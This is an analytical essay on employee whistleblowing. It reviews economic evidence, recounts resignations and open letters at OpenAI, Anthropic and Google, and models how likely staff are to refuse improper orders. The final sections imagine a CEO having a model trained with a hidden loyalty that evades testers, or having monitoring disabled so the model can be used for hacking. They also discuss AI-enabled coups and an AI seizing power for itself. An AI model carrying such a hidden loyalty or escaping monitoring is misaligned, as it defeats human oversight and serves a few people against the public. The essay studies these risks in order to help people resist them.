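Unemployment benefits, like savings, support people who lose their jobs, and governments sometimes change them for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees became more willing to report dangerous workplaces after large increases in US benefits. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the additional complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated where financial support should matter most, in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

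Another version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if whistleblowers never lost their jobs. This is an extrapolation, because no increase in benefits fully compensates for losing a job, but it suggests that fear of dismissal keeps a substantial minority of would-be complainants silent.

Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a cut in unemployment benefits. In 2013 North Carolina reduced its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the number of weeks it would pay from 26 to 20. Nobody can count the victims who then kept quiet, so the researchers looked at the strength of the complaints that people still made. If five people with complaints of varying strength would normally come forward, perhaps only the three with the strongest cases will do so when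 losing a job becomes more costly. The share of complaints with merit then rises because the weaker ones are no longer filed.

This share rose by seven percentage points in North Carolina, an increase of more than 30% relative to other states. The inference holds only if harassment itself did not change. A complaint also counted as having merit if the employer settled, so a change in employers' willingness to settle could distort the result. People who report harassment are usually its victims, unlike an accountant who reports a false entry. Even so, this study and the one on safety complaints had results in the same direction.

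Unemployment benefits affect how much income people lose while out of work. To study the chance of finding another job, Dahl and Knepper used changes in unemployment within each state and industry. Each extra percentage point of unemployment raised the probability that a complaint had merit by 0.5% to 0.7%. Job prospects seem to matter, but the effect in this evidence is small. A general unemployment rate is a crude measure of one person's prospects, though, since a sought-after engineer can find work in a recession.

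Financial analysts who are in demand with employers may be more willing to expose fraud. Of the 20 analysts who exposed frauds in the sample that Dyck and colleagues studied, half already had an "All Star" ranking, which makes banks compete to hire them, compared with only 10% of the other analysts covering the same companies. The stars may have felt safer, or investors may simply have taken more notice of them. This is only a rough guide to how employees behave, because analysts work for banks rather than the companies they write about, so they risk less than an employee would.

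Whistleblowers may find work more easily than people fear. Dey and colleagues traced 89 of them through a professional networking site. On average they found a new job within about a year, though 35% changed industry. For 52% the new job was as good as the old one or better, for 10% it was worse, and 21% became self-employed. But people whose careers have collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, and so less likely to be in the sample.

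Contracts can also rule out jobs that an employee seems able to take. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr report an experiment with about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, some of which included a clause against working for a competitor. Removing the clause increased moves between the competing employers by 30% to 57%. The experiment didn't test whether people who are free to move also object more. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) argues that confidentiality agreements discourage people from voicing concerns or changing jobs even when employers never enforce them.

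Legal protection from dismissal is another substitute for private wealth. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied US states that stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. They attribute 14% of the fall in fatal workplace injuries between 1979 and 1994 to these protections. They measured safety rather than reporting, and some of the effect may come from the protection of compensation claims. Still, it's hard to see how such a law could prevent accidents unless employees spoke up more or employers expected them to.

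### Professional standards and personal liability

A profession can influence its members through conscience or through fear of punishment, and most of the evidence concerns fear. Avoiding legal liability seemed to be a motive for about six of the 17 named employees in the fraud sample. One of them, Weston Smith, a vice-president at the healthcare company HealthSouth, was still sentenced to 27 months.

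His sentence shows why liability can encourage either refusal or silence. An accountant who could be held liable has a strong reason to refuse the first false entry. Once she has signed several, she may stay silent for fear of the same law, just as Adam Rosendorff's licence gave him more to fear from disclosure at Theranos.

After the US tightened auditors' duties in 2002, their share of the frauds exposed by people outside management rose from 6% to 24%. Dyck and colleagues can't say which reform was responsible. Auditors faced more liability and had to assess companies' internal controls, and they were now hired by independent directors rather than by the managers they were checking.

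The share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13% over the same period, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had given them new protection against dismissal. Part of that fall reflects the rise in the auditors' share. Leaving auditors out, employees exposed about 19% of the remaining frauds before the reforms and 17% after. There's no sign that the protection made employees more willing to expose fraud, though it would be wrong to conclude that they had become more timid.

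Professional standing can also be a weakness that an employer exploits. *Optimizing Whistleblowing* (Rodrigues, 2022) describes a Delta Air Lines pilot whose mental fitness was questioned after she raised concerns. A psychiatrist diagnosed her with a disorder, which threatened her career as well as her job at Delta, because a pilot declared unfit can't fly for any employer. Other psychiatrists later found that she didn't have the disorder, and a judge ruled that Delta had retaliated against her and awarded her $500,000.

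Employees who try to protect patients may also lack legal protection. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) describes how two employees of an Ohio dental practice, Blackburn and Esposito, warned their employer that a colleague was endangering patients. The practice fired Esposito and allegedly fired Blackburn too. Their claim under Ohio's whistleblower law failed before trial.

There is little evidence on the role of conscience. These cases and figures don't show whether a nurse or engineer who takes her profession's code seriously is more likely to refuse than one who hardly thinks about it. To find out, researchers would need to compare members of the same profession who saw the same wrongdoing but cared about the code to different degrees. At WorldCom, some of the staff who thought their job was to enter numbers were qualified accountants, which suggests that qualifications alone aren't enough.

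Many employees have no such code. Van Loo (2026) raises the possibility of treating ordinary employees as having a duty to society as well as to shareholders. Such a duty would give Tomas a standard from outside the helmet company even if he belonged to no profession, but it might change very little if nobody enforced it.

### Knowing whom to tell

Contacts are probably the easiest of the four ties to provide. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know that regulators run whistleblowing programmes, or doubt that anyone will investigate a tip. The survey of US federal employees modestly supports this, since understanding the official bodies was associated with slightly more reporting. But neither source measures how much it helps to know a lawyer or journalist personally.

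The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a legal channel for their evidence as well as a financial reward. A whistleblower's suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates, and the department then decides whether to join it. This makes the comparison between healthcare and other industries harder to interpret, because a hospital clerk may have spoken up for the money or because she could see where to take her evidence. The appeal court decisions are better evidence of the effect of money, since the reward changed when the channel already existed.

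Some contacts are also more useful than others. Of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers uncovered, ten appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Dyck and colleagues suggest that only large, well-established papers may have the credibility to break such stories or be able to afford to lose an advertiser. Even a willing friend at a small local paper might therefore be unable to help.

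### Starting to object and holding out

Nearly all of this evidence is about formal complaints to courts or government agencies, so it can't show that savings make someone more likely to question a figure in a meeting or tell a manager that a test has failed. Tyler Shultz had complained to Holmes long before he needed his parents' help with legal bills. Among federal employees, fear of reprisal didn't predict who had reported wrongdoing, and most of those reports were internal.

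Money may matter more for what people do after a manager has ignored them. In most of the False Claims Act suits, whistleblowers said the company had ignored the problem, and it opened an internal investigation in only 6%. When rewards increased, the proportion of whistleblowers who had complained internally first didn't fall. This is consistent with people raising a concern much as they would have anyway, then considering what they could lose or gain when deciding whether to take it further.

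Outside ties can also help start resistance, as well as prolong it. For an employee like Tomas, who has already decided that the practice is wrong and knows where to report it, benefits or savings could determine whether he rings the hotline or does nothing. Some of the additional safety complaints after benefits rose probably came from people like him. Others may have come from people who had already objected to their supervisor, and a count of complaints doesn't distinguish the two groups.

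Some employees have already lost their jobs when they expose fraud. Five of the 17 named employees brought wrongful dismissal suits, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether their companies had fired them for objecting internally or whether they exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. If they acted in revenge, they had little left to lose at work, whatever their savings.

### Outside ties that favour silence

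A relative or adviser outside the company can still depend on it or believe in it, as Tyler Shultz's grandfather did. An employee whose closest friends have invested in the company may find it harder to report fraud than one with no wealthy friends. A large family may offer an employee support, but it may also mean that more people rely on her income.

Professional networks can work like this too. Audit firms that exposed a client's fraud lost that client half the time, compared with about 15% of the time when the fraud came to light in some other way, and they didn't clearly gain new clients to compensate. After the SEC suspended an Arthur Andersen partner for improper professional conduct in the Waste Management scandal, the firm promoted that partner. A younger accountant there would have had a professional code, a qualification and plenty of colleagues outside the client company, but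 could still reasonably have concluded that others in her profession preferred her to keep quiet.

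## Who has objected at AI companies so far?

Staff at the leading AI companies should find it easier to object because rival employers compete to hire them. But many hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, which may encourage silence. Dozens have objected publicly since 2023, and more than a thousand have signed letters. Almost all of them objected to a strategy or to the risks their company was taking, such as racing a competitor. Few are known to have refused an order to do something plainly wrong, like falsifying a test.

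### Kokotajlo's shares and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, as saying that it barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the ban existed.

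People who didn't sign within 60 days could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $2 million at risk, according to TIME. He estimated that the shares made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, but said his family was doing fine. Someone online offered to try to raise money to replace part of the loss.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity (shares an employee has fully earned) and wouldn't do so if someone refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for taking it back, and said that he hadn't known and was embarrassed. Kokotajlo may therefore have given up less than he expected, but he believed he would lose the money when he made his decision. Tyler Shultz had similarly expected a ruinous lawsuit when he refused to sign a retraction for Theranos.

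The exit agreement also makes objectors hard to count, because a researcher who left in disgust and signed would have looked the same as one who left happily. Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Some of them may have wanted a different job.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against those who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them enough, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many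 of the dangers they feared weren't yet regulated.

Five of the 13 signers still worked at the company they were criticising or at a rival. Four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his. Only two of the eight former employees withheld their names. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern at Theranos and Facebook, where people mostly spoke publicly once they had no job there to lose.

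Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers called the company reckless without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the missing detail. According to The Decoder, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee. But Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee, so it might not have reassured an employee who was worried about his decisions.

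### The resignations of 2024 to 2026

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leaving did not end his career, and he now leads safety research at Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. The American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. He reportedly told colleagues that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

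Two more researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Futurism called his letter "painfully devoid of specifics". He also said the world was in peril from several crises besides AI, so it's hard to know how much Anthropic's conduct contributed to his leaving. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, objected to advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to exploit what users confided in the chatbot. OpenAI said advertisements wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers.

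Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI more capable than people. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he says OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's had but felt locked into the race.

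Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, writes that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also cited its testing for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development.

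David Robinson objected to how OpenAI was already working. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches over three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he announced his resignation and argued that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its protections. Robinson said this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

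The attention each person received is a poor guide to how serious the objection was. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to the public having turned against data centres in the months before Coxon resigned.

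### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superhuman AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

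Unlike the technicians who deleted data points at Theranos, these colleagues acknowledged the danger openly, and they may sincerely believe that the world is safer with them inside Anthropic than outside it. If a rival would build the same system less carefully, resigning could make things worse. But anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job can make the same argument, and people easily believe arguments that suit them. Neither their statements nor Coxon's resignation can show who judged the situation better.

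Agreeing with Coxon was also less risky than the size of the disagreement might suggest. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". An employee who publicly agrees with the chief executive may be sincere, but isn't defying anyone.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the largest safety statement by AI company staff, with 1,171 employee signatures by July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. It didn't ask the signers' own employers to stop anything, and junior researchers could see that very senior people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

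### Letters about military work

Staff letters in early 2026 made more direct demands. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and labelled the company a risk to military supply chains. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said ruled out both uses.

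An open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. It had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI by 28 February, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and nearly 900 in total by 10 March. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that organisers verified the signers but let them stay anonymous, and that about half of the first 450 or so did. More than 100 Google AI employees sent another letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

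Google has more than 180,000 employees, so its 573 signers were about three in every thousand. Support was probably stronger than that share suggests, since most Google staff don't work on AI and many may never have seen the letter. Senior staff dissented too. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, and he joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a court filing on its behalf, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

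Nolan also reports that OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, quit over the Pentagon deal after about 16 months in the job. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected to the decision and to how quickly the company made it. She didn't allege that anyone had told her to build such a weapon.

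In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and several resigned. Google then let the contract lapse, though Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Current and former staff think employees have lost much of their influence since then, according to Fortune (2026). Staff at Google DeepMind responded in May 2026 by voting on whether to unionise, and raised the possibility of refusing to work on core products such as the Gemini assistant.

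### When nearly everyone at OpenAI signed

The most successful staff protest at an AI company supported its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

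The board controlled the company and had a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit. If the directors were right to remove Altman, over 90% of the staff helped to defeat the main check on him, but if the directors were wrong, the signers resisted a bad decision at some risk to themselves.

Loyalty is the most obvious explanation. Many employees admired Altman and thought the company would fall apart without him. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and those shares would have become almost worthless if the company collapsed. The risk of signing was also fairly low because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left.

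Peer pressure probably added signatures. Some staff later told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign, and the pressure must have grown as the number of holdouts shrank. Two rebels were enough to sway many of the students in Palermo, and the last few dozen holdouts at OpenAI faced hundreds of colleagues who had signed. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a board member had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

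Staff also had reasonable grounds to distrust the board. It had given them almost no specifics, and the letter's signatories complained that it had produced no written evidence. According to OpenAI's summary, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required it.

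These explanations are almost impossible to separate because so many people signed. If the share sale was the main reason, long-serving staff with many shares should have signed more readily than recent recruits with few, but when more than nine in ten sign, there is hardly any difference to measure. The letter shows that AI company staff can act together quickly when their money, their friendships and their view of the company's interests all favour the same side, which has rarely been the case for people objecting to the company's strategy.

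### How the objectors compare with those elsewhere

| Person | Role | Time at the company | Money and outside ties | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | 2022–2024 | Put about $2 million in shares at risk | OpenAI wouldn't handle advanced AI responsibly |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of a safety team, OpenAI | Over three years | Soon joined Anthropic | Products had priority over safety |
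| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | About two years | Little known | Pressure to set values aside |
| Zoë Hitzig | Researcher, OpenAI | About two years | Fellowship at Harvard | Advertisements in ChatGPT |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of hardware and robotics, OpenAI | Nov 2024 – Mar 2026 | Earlier career at Apple and Meta | The Pentagon deal |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Four months | Gave up unvested Anthropic shares; kept OpenAI shares | A reckless race to superhuman AI |
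| David Robinson | Lead author of safety reports, OpenAI | Three and a half years | Little known | A culture without enough care |

All seven had served for less than five years, but this is weak evidence that newcomers object more. OpenAI has grown from about 770 people in late 2023 to several thousand, so most of its employees are probably fairly new. Robinson described himself as among the longest-serving people there after only three and a half years. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months but in the industry for three years, so he was hardly new to how such companies work.

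The objectors' ranks varied as much as those of the resisters at Boeing and WorldCom. Marks said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he's right, the theory that seniority stops people from noticing a problem doesn't fit these companies very well. Senior staff there may see the danger clearly and carry on because they think stopping alone would be useless, or because they trust themselves more than their rivals.

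Kokotajlo, Leike, Sharma and Robinson all had jobs concerned with safety or governance, much as Erika Cheung and Cynthia Cooper had jobs that involved checking. But at an AI company, it is harder to separate the effect of the job from the effect of the person's values, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for safety work and might have objected in any job. Coxon and Kalinowski are useful exceptions because neither had a safety job.

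The prospect of losing shares hasn't kept everyone quiet. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his OpenAI shares, which probably made the loss easier to bear but also gave him a financial interest in one of the two companies he was criticising. According to Axios, earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited until their shares vested. Colleagues who kept quiet to protect their shares have no reason to announce it, so we can't judge from the known objectors how strong that influence is.

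### Few known refusals of an order

Unlike Cheung, who had a clear rule to point to when her quality controls failed, most of these people had none. No accepted rule specifies how fast a company may develop AI, and colleagues who saw the same evidence as Coxon reached a different conclusion about whether to stay. The objectors' behaviour is therefore an uncertain guide to what AI company staff would do if somebody gave them a clearly improper order.

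Kokotajlo came closest to refusing a specific demand, but the demand was about what he could say after leaving. If DeepMind's staff do refuse to work on Gemini, that would be a clearer case of refusing an instruction.

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in autumn 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* in reporting that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. This would count as external whistleblowing if they were trying to expose a danger that managers had ignored, but not if they were careless or were merely discussing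 research with people they trusted.

Some employees may also have refused without anyone outside the company hearing of it. If a researcher refuses to remove an awkward result from a safety report and the manager gives way, the researcher has no reason to resign over it. At WorldCom, the managers who refused to make false entries became known only because investigators searched the company's records and published what they found. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed thousands of OpenAI documents after Altman's dismissal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's conclusions.

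## Who would be likely to refuse an improper order at an AI lab?

A plainly wrong order would test AI company staff differently from a dispute over strategy. Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company asks a few employees to train its next model to be secretly loyal to him. The model would behave normally for customers and testers, but would favour his interests whenever it could do so unnoticed, and would build the same loyalty into any later model it helped to train. Or suppose he wants something quicker, and asks them to switch off the monitoring on the company's most capable internal model so that he can use it to break into government computers. There is no public evidence that anyone has given either order, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, treat both hidden loyalties and private access to very capable AI as realistic ways for a small group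 to seize power.

### Why leaders have needed other people's consent

Seizing power has usually required the help of many people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decrees and workers to keep the economy going, and his rule is at risk if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that this dependence spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could end that dependence. A leader whose AI systems can fight, administer and do research no longer has to persuade people to do those things.

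The same check exists on a smaller scale inside an AI company, because building a hidden loyalty into a model has so far required people to write the training examples, run the training, keep it out of the company's records and get the model past its testers. Any of them could refuse or tell somebody. As AI systems learn to do these tasks, the chief executive could have a model's safeguards removed and give it more of the work.

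Companies are automating research for ordinary commercial reasons. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds. A company that succeeds will need fewer people for almost everything, including work that people ought to refuse to do.

AI would be a risky accomplice, though. A comment on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and not for itself, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A cautious chief executive would therefore want a few engineers to check that the AI was loyal as intended, and those engineers could still refuse, but a reckless chief executive might skip the check.

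### Who would be asked, and who might notice

The chief executive would probably begin with senior people he had worked with for years. The evidence on rank is mixed, but a senior researcher is probably less likely than the average employee to refuse in this case, because the order comes from the top and he has chosen people whose loyalty he feels sure of. That conclusion rests on fairly weak evidence. She would also understand immediately what the training was for, and he might struggle to replace her.

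Anthropic has more people of nearly equal standing at the top than most companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that its seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders. A founder who wanted Anthropic's model to serve him alone would have to win over or deceive six near-equals. But the founders are also old colleagues, and people are less willing to report someone they feel close to.

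Recent hires are a less likely source of refusals than the Theranos story might suggest. The evidence that being new makes people object is weak, and nobody would tell a newcomer about an improper plan anyway. A newcomer might still discover one by accident. An engineer in her first month could ask why a training run includes thousands of undocumented examples, which her colleagues haven't noticed because they stopped reading the file lists long ago. But she would probably accept the first plausible answer, since she couldn't yet tell what was normal.

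Safety and security staff are the most likely to refuse. Their jobs involve checking things, as did the jobs of most of the known resisters at other companies. The evidence is observational and can't separate the effect of the job from that of the person's values, but that matters little for predicting who would refuse.

These staff would also be hard to avoid entirely, because they test the model before release and control the logs that show who changed it. The chief executive could try to get around them by giving the testers a clean copy, or by telling the security team that the training run was secret government work. That might well succeed, but it would create more records for someone to find.

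The evidence on people with professional or research ties elsewhere is moderately good for financial ties but much weaker for ties of job prospects or professional conscience. AI researchers can usually find other work, but they have no equivalent of a doctor's licence to lose. A researcher who hopes to return to a university may care a great deal about what other scientists would think of her if the loyalty came to light, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

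### Shares that employees can now sell

Employees with large shareholdings are the hardest group to predict, and Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made predicting their behavior more complicated. Companies that list their shares usually stop insiders from selling for several months. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic let current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders sell up to 315 million shares from the first trading day. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83.

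EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes draft terms that capped these early sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. More shares become available on the dates below, but they belong to various insiders and investors, so the figures don't show how much employees can sell.

| Date | Shares released from lock-up |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
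| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| In stages over about a year | The rest |

Suppose an engineer owned 100,000 vested shares and sold a tenth of them at $83. She has $830,000 before tax, enough to live on for years or to pay a legal bill larger than Tyler Shultz's. Her other 90,000 shares are worth about $7.5 million at the same price. She keeps them if she resigns quietly, but she loses about $3.7 million if she exposes a hidden loyalty and the share price halves. The listing has therefore made it much easier for her to resign than to explain her reasons publicly.

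Shares that haven't vested have a different effect, since an employee normally loses those just by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did.

She should depend less on the share price as the lock-up ends, and by late 2027 she could have sold everything and put the money elsewhere. *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* (Pau) gives a reason to sell early, since staff at the chipmaker Cerebras who kept their newly listed shares saw them fall sharply within six months. But many employees believe in their company and keep their shares, and companies usually grant new ones. If she learned of the hidden loyalty before selling, she couldn't safely sell first and report it afterwards, because trading on inside information is illegal.

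The evidence that owning shares keeps people quiet is circumstantial, and it comes from ordinary staff at companies accused of misreporting, not from engineers with millions of dollars. Someone with that much money may care less about losing half of it than an accountant cares about losing a bonus. The founders are an extreme case. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have about $4 billion after giving away the pledged 80%.

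Anthropic's employees also gain a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class E shares for staff other than the founders, which have no economic value and carry votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) calls them tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. An independent trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees could therefore protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders, or help defeat it, as OpenAI's staff helped defeat a board that had dismissed their chief executive.

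### The chance that at least one person refuses

The number of people a plan needs can matter as much as who they are. Let *n* be the number of people the chief executive can't do without, and let *p* be the chance that each of them refuses. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

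| Chance that each person refuses | 1 person needed | 3 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 26% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | Over 99% |

No study has measured *p* for an order like this. The experiments with students suggest values from about 3% (those who refused and reported, in Amsterdam) to 21% (those who refused without an ally, in Palermo). An AI researcher would have far more to lose than these students, but the order would also be far worse.

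If each employee has a 10% chance of refusing, a plan that needs ten people has a 65% chance of meeting at least one refusal, and a plan that needs three has a 27% chance. If AI takes over seven of the ten jobs, the chief executive's risk of a refusal falls by more than half, even though the remaining employees are no more obedient. If AI does all the work, no employee has to consent, and only the model could refuse.

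Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, and to audit their models for secret loyalties. Training a model to reject these requests would help. But identical copies of a model will mostly respond the same way to the same request, so a thousand copies don't provide a thousand separate chances of refusal. Someone able to retrain the model could also remove the refusals, though for now they might need another engineer's help.

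The formula also holds only if nobody can replace the person who refuses. At WorldCom, when David Schneeman and Dolores DiCicco wouldn't make improper entries, someone at head office made them instead. Suppose each of ten jobs has one reserve who is just as likely to refuse. A job goes undone only if both people refuse, which has a 1% chance when *p* is 10%. The chance that at least one of the ten jobs goes undone falls from 65% to about 10%.

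Even so, each person who refuses knows about the plan and could expose it, though many wouldn't. Of the 26 students in Amsterdam who refused to write the message, only five also reported the experimenter. If one in five refusers reports, a person with a 10% chance of refusing has a 2% chance of refusing and reporting. Among ten such people, the chance that at least one does both is about 18%.

### Why the decisions wouldn't be independent

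A competent plotter would choose people carefully, which lowers *p*. If he found ten people who each had a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse is 18%. With three such people, it is 6%. He would have better information for choosing them than a personality questionnaire, which couldn't identify them reliably. He has seen how his staff behaved in earlier disputes, and he can test them with something small, such as asking them to leave an awkward result out of an internal memo.

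Leaders sometimes misjudge people, however. Elizabeth Holmes hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director at Theranos, and he told her that the company's machines had apparently never worked. Asking for help with an improper plan is also dangerous, because an employee who seems loyal may be shocked by the request. An AI lab's chief executive might therefore settle for fewer helpers and a slower plan.

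Hand-picking a team lowers each member's chance of refusing and also makes their decisions more alike. Suppose there's an even chance that the whole team completely trusts the person who picked it, in which case nobody refuses, and an even chance that it doesn't, in which case each member has a 20% chance of refusing. Each member's overall chance of refusing is then 10%. With ten members, the chance of at least one refusal is 45%, compared with 65% if they decided independently, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If all ten were so close that they always made the same decision, the chance would be 10%, and the other nine would add no protection.

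Friendship can also help a refusal to spread. The students in Palermo were far more likely to refuse when two others beside them refused. A close team is less likely to have a member who refuses, but if two do, several more may follow, and the chief executive can't easily replace them all.

Secrecy removes that possibility, because helpers who don't know who the others are can't look for an ally or compare notes as Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz did. This makes their decisions more statistically independent, since they can't influence each other, but it also leaves each of them alone, which lowers *p*. They may also all have heard the same cover story. The chief executive might tell them that the loyalty is a safeguard in case a hostile government seizes the company, and if one sensible engineer believes this, the others probably will too.

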